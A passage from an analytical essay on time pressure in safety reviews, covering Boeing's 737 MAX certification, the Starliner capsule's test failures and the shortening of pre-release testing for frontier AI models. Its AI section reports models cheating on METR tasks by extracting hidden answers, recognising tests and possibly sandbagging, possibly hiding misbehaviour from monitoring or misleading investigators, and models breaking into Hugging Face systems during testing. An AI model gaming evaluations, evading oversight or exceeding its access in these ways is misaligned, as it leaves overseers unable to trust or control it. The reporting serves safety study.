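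The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and drew on seven surveys, but it did not publish the share of representatives who felt pressure. Its findings therefore can't show whether that share had fallen from the 39 percent in Boeing's 2016 survey. The panel also asked Boeing for data on whether the company's changes were working, but Boeing provided none.

The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). It had also cut Boeing's time to produce an action plan from six months to 90 days, according to a statement from Senator Cantwell's office. A regulator can set such a deadline without weakening a safety review, because it limits the company's time to make repairs and not the reviewers' time to check them.

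### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a "door plug" covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, and the two seats beside the hole happened to be empty. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory so that others could repair rivets, but they had not recorded the work, so nobody knew to inspect it afterwards.

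Workers told investigators they had felt pressure to work too fast and to do jobs they were not qualified for. This is evidence of schedule pressure in the factory, but the Board mainly blamed Boeing for failing to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. More time might not have helped a crew that did not know how to open the plug properly or that the job had to be recorded.

The 2020 Act mostly covered design approval, but the door plug accident was not caused by a design flaw. The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. The cap directly countered pressure to raise output, because managers had nothing to gain from pushing workers past 38. It also gave Boeing a commercial reason to improve quality, since the company needed the FAA's consent to build more. However, Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for much of 2024, so the cap often had no direct effect on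 output.

The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, nearly two years after the accident (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). By the summer of 2026 the limit had reached 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*), 24 percent above the original. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford expected Boeing to ask for further increases (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*).

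In October 2024 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective, and made 16 recommendations.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the company's FAA representatives to approve a MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If the allegation is right, a Boeing employee was still putting schedule pressure on a reviewer about three years after Congress outlawed interference, but the reviewer had made the right finding and the case reached the FAA.

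### Returning the final check to Boeing

Two weeks after proposing the fine, the FAA began to give Boeing back some of its authority to issue airworthiness certificates. Issuing one is the last step in building each aircraft and confirms that the aircraft matches its design, which a type certificate has already approved. The MAX jets that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had a dangerous design, which this check could not have corrected. The Alaska Airlines jet had an acceptable door-plug design, but Boeing had not built the aircraft to match it.

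The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production quality problems, for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued the certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that after eight months, the two had produced "comparable production quality findings". On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

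Alternating weeks made for a fairer comparison than simply returning the authority and waiting for trouble, since both sides checked aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and a final check finds only certain faults. Suppose Boeing built 42 MAX jets a month and certified half of them, or about 168 in eight months. If one in 500 had a serious hidden fault, the chance that none of Boeing's 168 had one would be

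(1 − 1/500)^168 ≈ 71%.

The trial could therefore show that Boeing was about as good as the FAA at finding common defects, but it could provide little evidence about rare ones.

The FAA's stronger argument is that its inspectors can do more good earlier in production. In a statement on the first stage of the return, the agency said it would have more inspectors watching critical assembly work and checking that mechanics followed the approved design (FAA, 2025). The door plug failure supports this. The FAA was issuing all the MAX's airworthiness certificates when Alaska Airlines received its new jet in 2023, and its final check did not reveal the missing bolts. An inspector at the right place on the assembly line would have had a better chance of noticing that workers had opened the plug.

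### The cockpit-alert deadline

The 2020 Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system from 27 December 2022, a deadline that Congress later changed. Boeing had left such a system out of the earlier MAX models under an exception. It did not plan to install one on the MAX 7 and MAX 10 either, because it expected the FAA to certify them before the deadline. By 2022, it was clear that the FAA would not certify them in time.

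Boeing argued that all MAX models should have the same cockpit because pilots would switch between them, and different alerts could confuse pilots in an emergency. Its chief executive, David Calhoun, said the company might cancel the MAX 10 if it had to redesign the cockpit. Families of the crash victims opposed an extension. So did the union representing American Airlines pilots, which argued that modern alerts would reduce confusion when several things went wrong at once.

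Boeing's safety argument was reasonable for airlines that already flew the MAX, but it could justify keeping an old cockpit indefinitely, because each new model would have to match the one before it. Enforcing the deadline, however, would not have improved any of the MAX 8s and 9s already in service.

If the FAA's review ran past the 27 December deadline, Boeing would have to redesign the cockpit. A rule meant to make aircraft safer therefore gave the company and its supporters a reason to hurry the safety review.

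In December 2022 Congress waived the deadline for both models, as Air Freight News reported in *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. The alerting rule now applies only to aircraft whose manufacturers applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, so the length of the FAA's review no longer determines which standard an aircraft must meet. The disadvantage is that an aircraft with an old application can stay exempt however long its review takes.

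Congress attached two safety conditions. The first was a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which estimates the angle from other flight data. This third estimate can help show which of the aircraft's two vanes is wrong when they disagree. The second was a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. A false stall warning had shaken the captain's control column during both fatal flights.

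Boeing agreed to build these features into the MAX 10, but Congress required them on the rest of the MAX fleet too. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) gives the timetable. Starting one year after the MAX 10's certification, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for any new MAX without them. Starting three years after certification, no MAX may fly without them. The compromise gave up the modern alerting system on two models in return for better protection against a faulty vane on every MAX. Because a faulty vane had set off both crashes, this trade was good for safety, provided that airlines meet the later deadlines.

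### Slower certification and its costs

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October. The MAX 7 first flew in March 2018, according to The Inquirer (2026), so its certification came more than eight years after its first flight. The first MAX model, the MAX 8, took about 13 months from first flight to certification.

The new law explains only part of the difference. The FAA was also dealing with the grounding of the MAX fleet, and Boeing had technical problems to solve. One was an engine anti-ice system that could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. In 2023 Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the FAA could certify the MAX 7 before the company fixed the system. It withdrew the request weeks after the door-plug accident. The FAA (2026) then required a redesign before approving the aircraft. The extra time produced a safety improvement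 that the exemption would have postponed.

The agency also performed or directly reviewed significant work on the MAX 7's flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts. It had largely left this kind of work to Boeing on the first MAX.

Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the MAX 10 was the first airliner the FAA certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights. In July 2026, Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported that flight testing was finished but only 32 percent of the system safety assessments were complete. The rest had to be finished in about three months.

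That pace could mean reviewers were rushed at the end, especially since Bedford had publicly predicted approval by the end of the year. It could also mean most of the assessments needed only a final signature. The percentages fit either explanation, but they show how much of a review can remain when an aircraft seems ready.

The wait for certification was expensive for airlines and for Boeing, which had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10, more than 30 percent of its outstanding MAX orders. Werner (2026) reported in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* that the first MAX 10 would go to the Canadian airline WestJet in 2027. Southwest, the largest buyer of the MAX 7, had scheduled no flights with that model through March 2027, according to Benzinga (2026). The airline had said it would need about six months after certification to prepare its manuals, training and cabins.

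Boeing's larger 777X has also had to wait. Aeronautics Magazine's *Boeing 777X Certification Delayed Again* (2026) reports that Bedford said in May 2026 that the FAA would not certify the aircraft that year, and places it behind the two MAX models in the agency's queue. If the agency is short of engineers, closer scrutiny of one aircraft can delay the next, though the 777X has also had technical problems.

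This harm is mostly financial, unlike the harm from delaying a drug for a fatal disease. But the wait for the MAX 10 also delayed a safety improvement, because Congress tied the deadline for the fleet's new angle-of-attack protections to the MAX 10's certification. Each month of delay gave airlines another month to fly older MAX jets without them. The final deadline is now October 2029, more than ten years after the crash in Ethiopia.

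## Boeing's Starliner tests, 2014 to 2026

While Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX, another part of the company was building Starliner, a capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Starliner flew without a crew in December 2019 and May 2022, and with two astronauts in June 2024. Thrusters failed on all three flights. The capsule landed safely each time, but in 2026 NASA classified the crewed flight as a Type A mishap, the category that includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia.

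### Buying flights instead of building a spacecraft

After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA depended on Russia's Soyuz capsules and paid as much as $90 million a seat, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA’s Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation*, an overview by the agency's inspector general. Under the Commercial Crew Program, the agency asked private companies to build and own new spacecraft and sell NASA flights on them. In 2014 it gave fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, and both companies agreed to be ready by 2017. NASA wanted two different systems so that it could still fly if one was delayed or grounded.

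Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays most of the cost of running late. Boeing's extra costs on Starliner passed $2 billion in 2025, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). A fixed price discourages waste, but it also makes the company pay for every test it adds. NASA also had less control over Starliner than over the Shuttle. It set requirements and had to certify the finished capsule, but it did not direct the design.

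NASA also paid Boeing to reduce delays, partly to keep it as a second provider. In 2019 NASA's inspector general questioned $187 million in such payments. A month before Starliner's first flight, Boeing replied that it had made "excellent progress on all outstanding technical challenges".

### The clock error of December 2019

Starliner lifted off on an Atlas V rocket on 20 December 2019. The rocket released it just short of orbit, and the capsule was supposed to fire its engines 31 minutes after launch to reach orbit. It timed its maneuvers with a clock set from the rocket's. NASA said the rocket sets the correct launch time during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown. Because of a coding error, Starliner read the time before then, so its clock was about 11 hours off.

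After separation, the software therefore ran commands for the wrong part of the mission. The capsule missed its burn, and its small thrusters fired far more than they should have, using up propellant. Flight controllers tried to step in, but an intermittent radio fault delayed their commands. They got Starliner into a stable orbit, but it no longer had enough fuel to reach the station. It landed in New Mexico two days later.

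The clock error prompted Boeing and NASA to check the software for the rest of the flight, and they found a second mistake. Before re-entry, the capsule discards its service module, the section that carries most of its engines. Burghardt reported in *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* that the mistake would have caused the service module to hit the capsule after the two separated. Engineers corrected the software while Starliner was still in orbit. If the clock had worked, they might not have checked the remaining software, and the service module could have hit the capsule.

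### Tests that stopped at separation

In February 2020 John Mulholland, who managed Starliner for Boeing, told reporters that the company had tested the mission's software in segments. Engineers tested the capsule's and the rocket's software together only up to the point where the capsule separates from the rocket. They tested the later phases in separate tests.

These tests missed the clock error. The joint test ended before the capsule had to act on the time it had read. The test that began after separation needed a starting time, and engineers supplied the correct one. In an end-to-end test, one continuous run through the whole mission, the capsule would have kept its own wrong time and missed the burn in the simulator.

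Mulholland said that a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and that the engineers had thought it more logical to test smaller pieces. He denied that they had knowingly taken a shortcut or that cost had been a factor. But he acknowledged that they would have seen this error if they had continued the joint test to the first burn, less than half an hour after separation, so the length of a full run does not explain why they missed it.

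Leaving out the longer test was also a poor way to save money. According to GeekWire, Boeing set aside $410 million for a possible repeat flight. Suppose an end-to-end run would have cost $10 million, probably a generous figure. It would have been worth the money if its chance of finding a fault that would otherwise force a repeat flight was more than

10 / 410 = 2.4%.

Overconfidence is therefore a more likely explanation than a deliberate attempt to save time or money, although people who are short of either do not always make such calculations.

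The best evidence that deadlines affected Starliner's testing is a later audit, NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, published in June 2026. It concluded that NASA had accepted Boeing's unrealistic launch and test schedules, and it linked these schedules to shortfalls in hardware, software, propulsion and flight simulator testing. Howell's *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026) quotes the audit's reference to "pressure to adhere to this aggressive schedule". But this finding is about the program in general and does not show that anyone ended the 2019 joint test early to meet a deadline. There was certainly a reason to hurry, since Boeing was two years late by then and SpaceX had already flown its own capsule to the station without a crew.

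A joint NASA and Boeing team found 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing. It first listed 61 corrective actions for the two software errors, and by July 2020 it had made 80 recommendations in all. Only seven of the 80 were changes to the software. Thirty-five concerned Boeing's processes and operations, including who took part in reviews, and 21 concerned testing and simulation. Boeing would now have to run an end-to-end test before every flight.

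NASA had also missed the errors. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, blamed insufficient oversight by the agency. He said NASA may have put more resources into checking SpaceX's software because SpaceX developed it in a less traditional way, while Boeing's methods were familiar. If so, NASA relied on its familiarity with Boeing's methods, which was weak evidence that the code worked. After the flight, NASA placed some of its own staff with Boeing's software team and planned more audits.

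### Thruster failures on three flights

A different problem delayed the second uncrewed flight in August 2021, when 13 of the 24 oxidizer valves in the service module stuck closed during launch preparations. Boeing replaced the whole module. Starliner reached the station in May 2022, but three of its thrusters failed on the way.

Ten thrusters had failed in 2019, when the clock error made them fire too often. Engineers could attribute the failures to this overuse, but tests before the flight had already shown that the thrusters could get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman later said that investigations of the first two flights often stopped at the immediate cause of a failure or accepted the failure as unexplained. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), he added that even the immediate cause they identified was sometimes wrong. An end-to-end software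 test could not have corrected such mistakes about the thrusters, because it does not heat a real one.

The third flight launched on 5 June 2024 with the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As Starliner approached the station the next day, its software shut off five thrusters because their internal pressure was outside its limits. The capsule could no longer move forward, and the crew had less control over where it pointed. Wilmore flew it by hand while controllers recovered four of the thrusters, enough to dock. Investigators later endorsed the decision to keep trying, because backing away or returning to Earth at once could have been more dangerous.

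Heat probably caused the failures by turning some of the oxidizer to vapor before it reached the thrusters and by making Teflon seals in the valves swell, which restricted the flow. Helium, which pushes the propellant through the system, also leaked from seven of the service module's eight manifolds because the seals were not compatible with the oxidizer.

NASA knew about the thruster risk and accepted it for the crewed flight. The investigators wrote that it did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Another problem dated from early in the design but was discovered only shortly before launch. Starliner did not meet NASA's requirement that it be able to leave orbit even after two failures in its propulsion system.

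### Always a few months from launch

In February 2025, NASA set up an independent team to investigate, and it released the team's 312-page report on 19 February 2026. The team interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers. In a letter to NASA staff, Isaacman wrote that more than 30 scheduled launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

The investigators found that in the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months (68 percent of the time) within six months of a planned launch. They concluded that this closeness to launch "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative" and contributed to fatigue and mistrust (quoted in SpaceQ, 2026).

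A program can run years late and still never have time for a thorough repair. Suppose the repair takes 18 months, and managers postpone the launch ten times, by four months each time. The delays total 40 months, enough to do the repair twice. But each time managers choose what to fix, they have only four months, so they pick something smaller. A single 18-month delay would have been shorter and would have solved the problem.

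Four and a half years passed between Starliner's first flight and its first crewed one, and engineers knew about the thruster heat throughout. Boeing is now redesigning the thruster valves and plans to finish before Starliner carries astronauts again in 2028. It could not have done exactly this redesign earlier, because engineers worked out the role of the swollen seals only after the 2024 flight. But it had time before that flight to test the thrusters at realistic temperatures, which might have revealed the swelling.

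The report listed three root causes, and schedule pressure was not one of them. The first was NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, which left the agency knowing too little about the capsule. The second was Boeing's weak systems engineering and too little supervision of its subcontractors. The third was a culture in the Commercial Crew Program that put the success of its providers ahead of technical rigor.

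That culture grew out of the wish for a second provider. Witnesses described a belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA acknowledged that the goal of having two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. Aerospace America reported that this goal sometimes overrode concerns about Starliner's technical problems.

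Postponing a launch relieves the pressure to meet a date, at least for a while, but not the pressure to have a second supplier. After each delay, NASA still had only one American capsule that could carry its crews. It had contracts with just two companies, so it could not reject Starliner without giving up the goal of having two suppliers. NASA's practical need for Starliner had become less urgent in 2020, when SpaceX began regular crewed flights, but the pressure continued. This suggests that managers had come to judge their own success by Boeing's.

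### The decision to bring Starliner home empty

Wilmore and Williams had expected to spend one or two weeks in space. While they waited on the station, engineers fired Starliner's thrusters in orbit and tested others on the ground in New Mexico to find out whether the capsule could bring them back safely.

The debate over how the crew would return went badly. Some of the people interviewed thought NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared arguing against the optimists to "pushing a rock uphill". Others remembered yelling. Engineers said they did not have enough time to study the data before meetings. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the decision was made at one.

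In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. Boeing had more confidence than NASA in predictions of how the thrusters would behave. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, referred to the lost Shuttles when he announced the decision.

The doubters were in a much better position than the engineers who had worried about Columbia. Five thrusters had already failed, so nobody could dismiss the danger as theoretical. The astronauts were safe on the station, and NASA's technical authorities had a formal say in the return. NASA had also badly wanted a second supplier, and having one allowed it to turn down Boeing's capsule and use SpaceX's instead. It launched the next SpaceX capsule with two empty seats, and Wilmore and Williams returned in it in March 2025.

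The launch went ahead in June despite doubts about the thrusters. Waiting would have meant another postponement after dozens of others. By August there was no launch date to meet and the evidence was stronger, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more.

Starliner landed safely in September, and any astronauts on board would have survived. During the descent, however, a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving a single thruster to control one direction of movement. The investigators wrote that the failure of that thruster too "would have resulted in a loss of crew". The earlier debate had been about the service module thrusters, but this failure supports the decision more generally because it shows that Starliner still had dangerous faults that nobody had predicted.

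### Twenty-one months to declare a mishap

NASA classifies an event as a Type A mishap if it costs at least $2 million or if a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight, with some exceptions. The crewed flight cost the agency about $200 million, and the capsule temporarily lost full control near the station. But NASA did not declare a mishap at the time, and the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself.

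Isaacman said that concern for the program's reputation had influenced this choice. NASA OIG attributed the 21-month delay to ambiguous rules. Both explanations may be right, since an unclear rule lets people choose the answer they prefer. But the cost was a hundred times the threshold, so ambiguity alone is not a very convincing explanation.

The delay also affected the crew's return. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, said that declaring a mishap or a close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who would decide and how. NASA labelled the uncrewed 2019 flight a "high-visibility close call" within months, but it made no such declaration about the 2024 flight, which had put lives at risk, until a new administrator had taken over.

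### Changes since the investigation

Isaacman has promised that NASA will not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the technical causes and fully qualify the propulsion system. He also said he did not want to set "endless target launch dates". At the time, NASA was planning to launch Starliner-1, an uncrewed cargo flight, in April 2026. The launch is now due in January 2027.

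According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026), NASA has redefined who is responsible for what during a mission and formed a team to review how Boeing qualifies the propulsion system. Boeing's mission managers now work directly with NASA's. By June, NASA and Boeing had closed 22 of the 28 anomalies from the crewed flight. NASA also agreed to the inspector general's recommendations that it get access to simulator tests of hardware and software changes and delay payments to Boeing until Starliner is certified. Delaying payments gives Boeing a stronger reason to finish certification, which could lead it to improve the work or to rush it.

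Boeing has fitted parts that keep heat out of the thrusters or carry it away, and has changed the software so that the thrusters fire less often. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that the thrusters ran about 100°F cooler in ground tests. Boeing has also changed the material and size of the helium seals.

The wish for two providers still influences NASA's plans. In November 2025, NASA cut Boeing's guaranteed flights from six to four. In June 2026, its inspector general questioned $127.9 million in payments for Starliner flights that might never take place. That September, NASA announced plans to use its options for a fifth and sixth flight, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). Emily B notes that Boeing would start work on these two flights and be paid for them only nearer the time, which limits what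 NASA could lose. In the meantime, NASA has bought three more SpaceX missions, so it does not need to hurry Starliner to keep the station staffed.

The International Space Station is due to retire around 2030, which leaves Boeing perhaps two years of crewed flights if the first goes ahead in mid-2028. Further delays would make Starliner less useful and could put pressure on whoever certifies it. NASA expects demand from private space stations after 2030, but none exist yet.

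Flying cargo first lets NASA test the cooling changes in space without risking a crew. But Boeing will not finish the redesigned thruster valves until after that flight. Under the current plan, the valves will first fly on Starliner-2, with astronauts on board, so the ground tests will have to reproduce the heat of a real mission.

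## Testing time before AI releases, 2023 to 2026

No American regulator has to approve a frontier model before its release. The company that built the model decides whether it is safe enough, as NASA did with the Shuttle, and how long to test it. Since 2025, testers have told reporters that they get much less time than they used to.

### How a company decides to release a model

A frontier model starts with a long training run, during which the company saves versions called checkpoints. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The company's staff often use the model for coding and research before the public can, which is known as internal deployment.

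In pre-deployment evaluations, testers check a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behavior, such as deceiving users. Companies run many of these tests themselves and invite outside groups to run others. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some outside testers versions of a model with and without its safeguards, so that they can distinguish a lack of ability from a refusal. Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. For GPT-5, OpenAI had experts work through their own biological scenarios with a version that refuses nothing, then judge how much it would help a novice.

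The company compares the results with limits it has set for itself. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group does this under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 the group found that two new models, o3 and o4-mini, stayed below the "High" threshold in all three risk categories the policy tracks. The group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision. If a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place before releasing it.

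A company can also build on its review of an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the new model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged very unlikely to act dangerously against its developers' intentions. Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies of this kind. Boeing similarly saved time by amending the 737's existing certificate. The shortcut is reasonable if the tests cover whatever has changed.

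### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models. The news summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about six months of testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names o3 as the new model and says OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless".

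Someone who knew about the GPT-4 tests said that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only two months into testing, Windows Central reported. If so, a test lasting a few days could have missed them.

OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and pointed to automated tests and the testing of nearly finished models. Automation can make up for some lost time. In the earlier model of a squeezed review, reviewers have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault in 180 days but only an 11 percent chance in seven. To restore the original odds, automation would have to make them

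180 / 7 ≈ 26 times as fast.

Software can run a fixed set of test questions much faster than people can, but it is less help to an expert who has to invent a new attack or work out what a strange answer means.

Automated testers may also be unreliable. In 2026, investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to examine about 1,200 AI agents and more than 70,000 messages after a security incident. The work took six days, but TNW (2026) reported that the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them, because a version of it had taken part in the incident. The same doubt could arise in release testing if a company uses one model to check another.

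OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the clearest case of a company setting a release date before it had the safety results. A source quoted by Windows Central said the company "planned the launch after-party before knowing if it was safe to launch". Yet outside experts had been testing GPT-4o for weaknesses since early March, about ten weeks before its release. Both accounts can be true because OpenAI's safety team and the outside experts ran different tests, so a single figure for testing time may not show that one part of the review was rushed.

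In July 2026, some outside testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model. They often shared a single connection to it with other testers, so they quickly reached its usage limits and could not run large tests. Because these testers had previously had weeks, their account also suggests that the few days reported in 2025 had not become universal.

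### What testers have published

Outside testers sometimes state how long they had to test a model, and companies sometimes disclose it in the reports they publish with the model. miclchen collected these statements in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and checked some of them by hand. The table gives the main figures since late 2024. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behavior, and SecureBio studies biological risks. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

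| Model | Released | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | less than a week |
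| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures do not show a steady decline. METR had about a week for the models released in February 2025 and two or three weeks for those it tested later that year, including o3, the model at the center of the Financial Times report. But AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell to three working days. The big drop came before September 2024, and the evidence for it depends heavily on GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for that model about seven months before its release but did not publish how long each had access. GPT-4's testing was also unusually long, so it is a poor guide to what was normal in 2023.

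The stronger finding is that all the periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most such evaluations.

Even two weeks of access to a model may allow only a few days of useful testing. According to its published log, METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second was the final version. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. METR collected its main results after the warning and concluded that the model was a modest, low-risk improvement on GPT-5. But it could not complete a like-for-like check of whether different supporting software would have made the model perform better.

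No public record tracks testing time across companies and models. Companies release many models without saying how long testing took, and they seldom disclose how long their own staff spent on each test. None of the published accounts identifies a harm that a longer test would have prevented. The case that testing is too short therefore depends on what testers say they could not do. That evidence is weaker than the evidence on drug deadlines, where researchers could count later warnings and withdrawals.

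### Problems that time alone would not solve

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how it counted cheating, which repeating the same tests for another month would not have settled. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) considered none of these figures reliable, and used other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

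METR also worried that future models might learn to hide misbehavior from the company's monitoring. It argued that testers could not check for this in an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Other tests cost too much. The company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder test of hacking ability, in which a model would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with only ten would cost up to $1 million.

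More testing time would help reveal dangers that develop slowly. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists long tasks, memory and large groups of agents as sources of problems that a short test may miss. For example, an eight-day test cannot show how a model behaves after three weeks of continuous work.

### How an AI release differs from a launch, an aircraft or a drug

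| | Shuttle launch | Airliner | Drug | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives final approval | NASA | FAA | FDA | The company that built it |
| What they approve | One flight | A design | A drug for stated uses | A model that may soon change |
| Who is most at risk before approval | Astronauts | Test crews | Trial volunteers | Possibly people outside the company |
| Whether they can withdraw it | Not after lift-off | Yes | Yes | Only if the company has not published the weights |

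Daniel Carpenter, whose studies linked near-deadline drug approvals to later safety problems, has also considered whether the FDA's methods would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe the agency's system as "approval regulation", in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. This works only if the regulator can identify the product, measure its risks and catch companies that avoid the process.

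The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug's molecule is the same for every patient, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of people, but an AI model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. Either change can make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new review and complete reviews fast enough to keep up with frequent releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, while the FDA's standard review takes ten months.

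The harms of AI are also much harder to predict than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know that many drugs strain the liver, and they can measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms people worry about from AI, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses tend to try the attacks they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

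Unlike a booster seal, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual, so a test may not settle whether it is safe. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably tell the group's tests from real work fairly easily. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell the difference too, even when it did not say so (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). A model may recognize a test without cheating on it. METR found no sign in 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning that it had deliberately underperformed, but considered this weak evidence.

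An AI model can be dangerous before its release, unlike an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf, because someone could steal it or it could do harm while employees are using it. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that external deployment "is just no longer the important barrier for harm". A review just before public release, however long, comes too late to prevent harm of this kind. An earlier review would be more like the FDA's check before human trials than its final decision on whether a company can sell a drug.

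Whether a company can withdraw a model after release depends on how it distributes the model. If customers use the model on the company's computers, the company can switch it off, much as the FAA can ground a fleet. A mistaken release then does less harm, provided the company notices the problem and is willing to lose the revenue. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. Publishing them is as irreversible as a launch, so the case for a long review before release is much stronger.

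As an extra check before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained the models to be more dangerous so it could estimate what an attacker could achieve. Few organizations could have repeated such a large experiment, so outside experts instead spent several weeks reviewing its methods and results. OpenAI changed parts of the experiment in response.

Finally, a regulator would need to enforce its rules. The United States had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell found nothing comparable for AI. A company could train a model without telling the regulator, or move the work abroad. But training a frontier model requires large data centers, whose owners might notice unreported training. The most advanced models may also continue to come from a few companies, which would be easier to monitor than hundreds.

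Carpenter and Ezell argue that the conditions necessary for approval regulation of AI do not yet exist but could develop, as they did for drugs over most of a century. But the FDA gained some of its powers only after crises, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from, which would leave little opportunity to learn from them.

### What carries over

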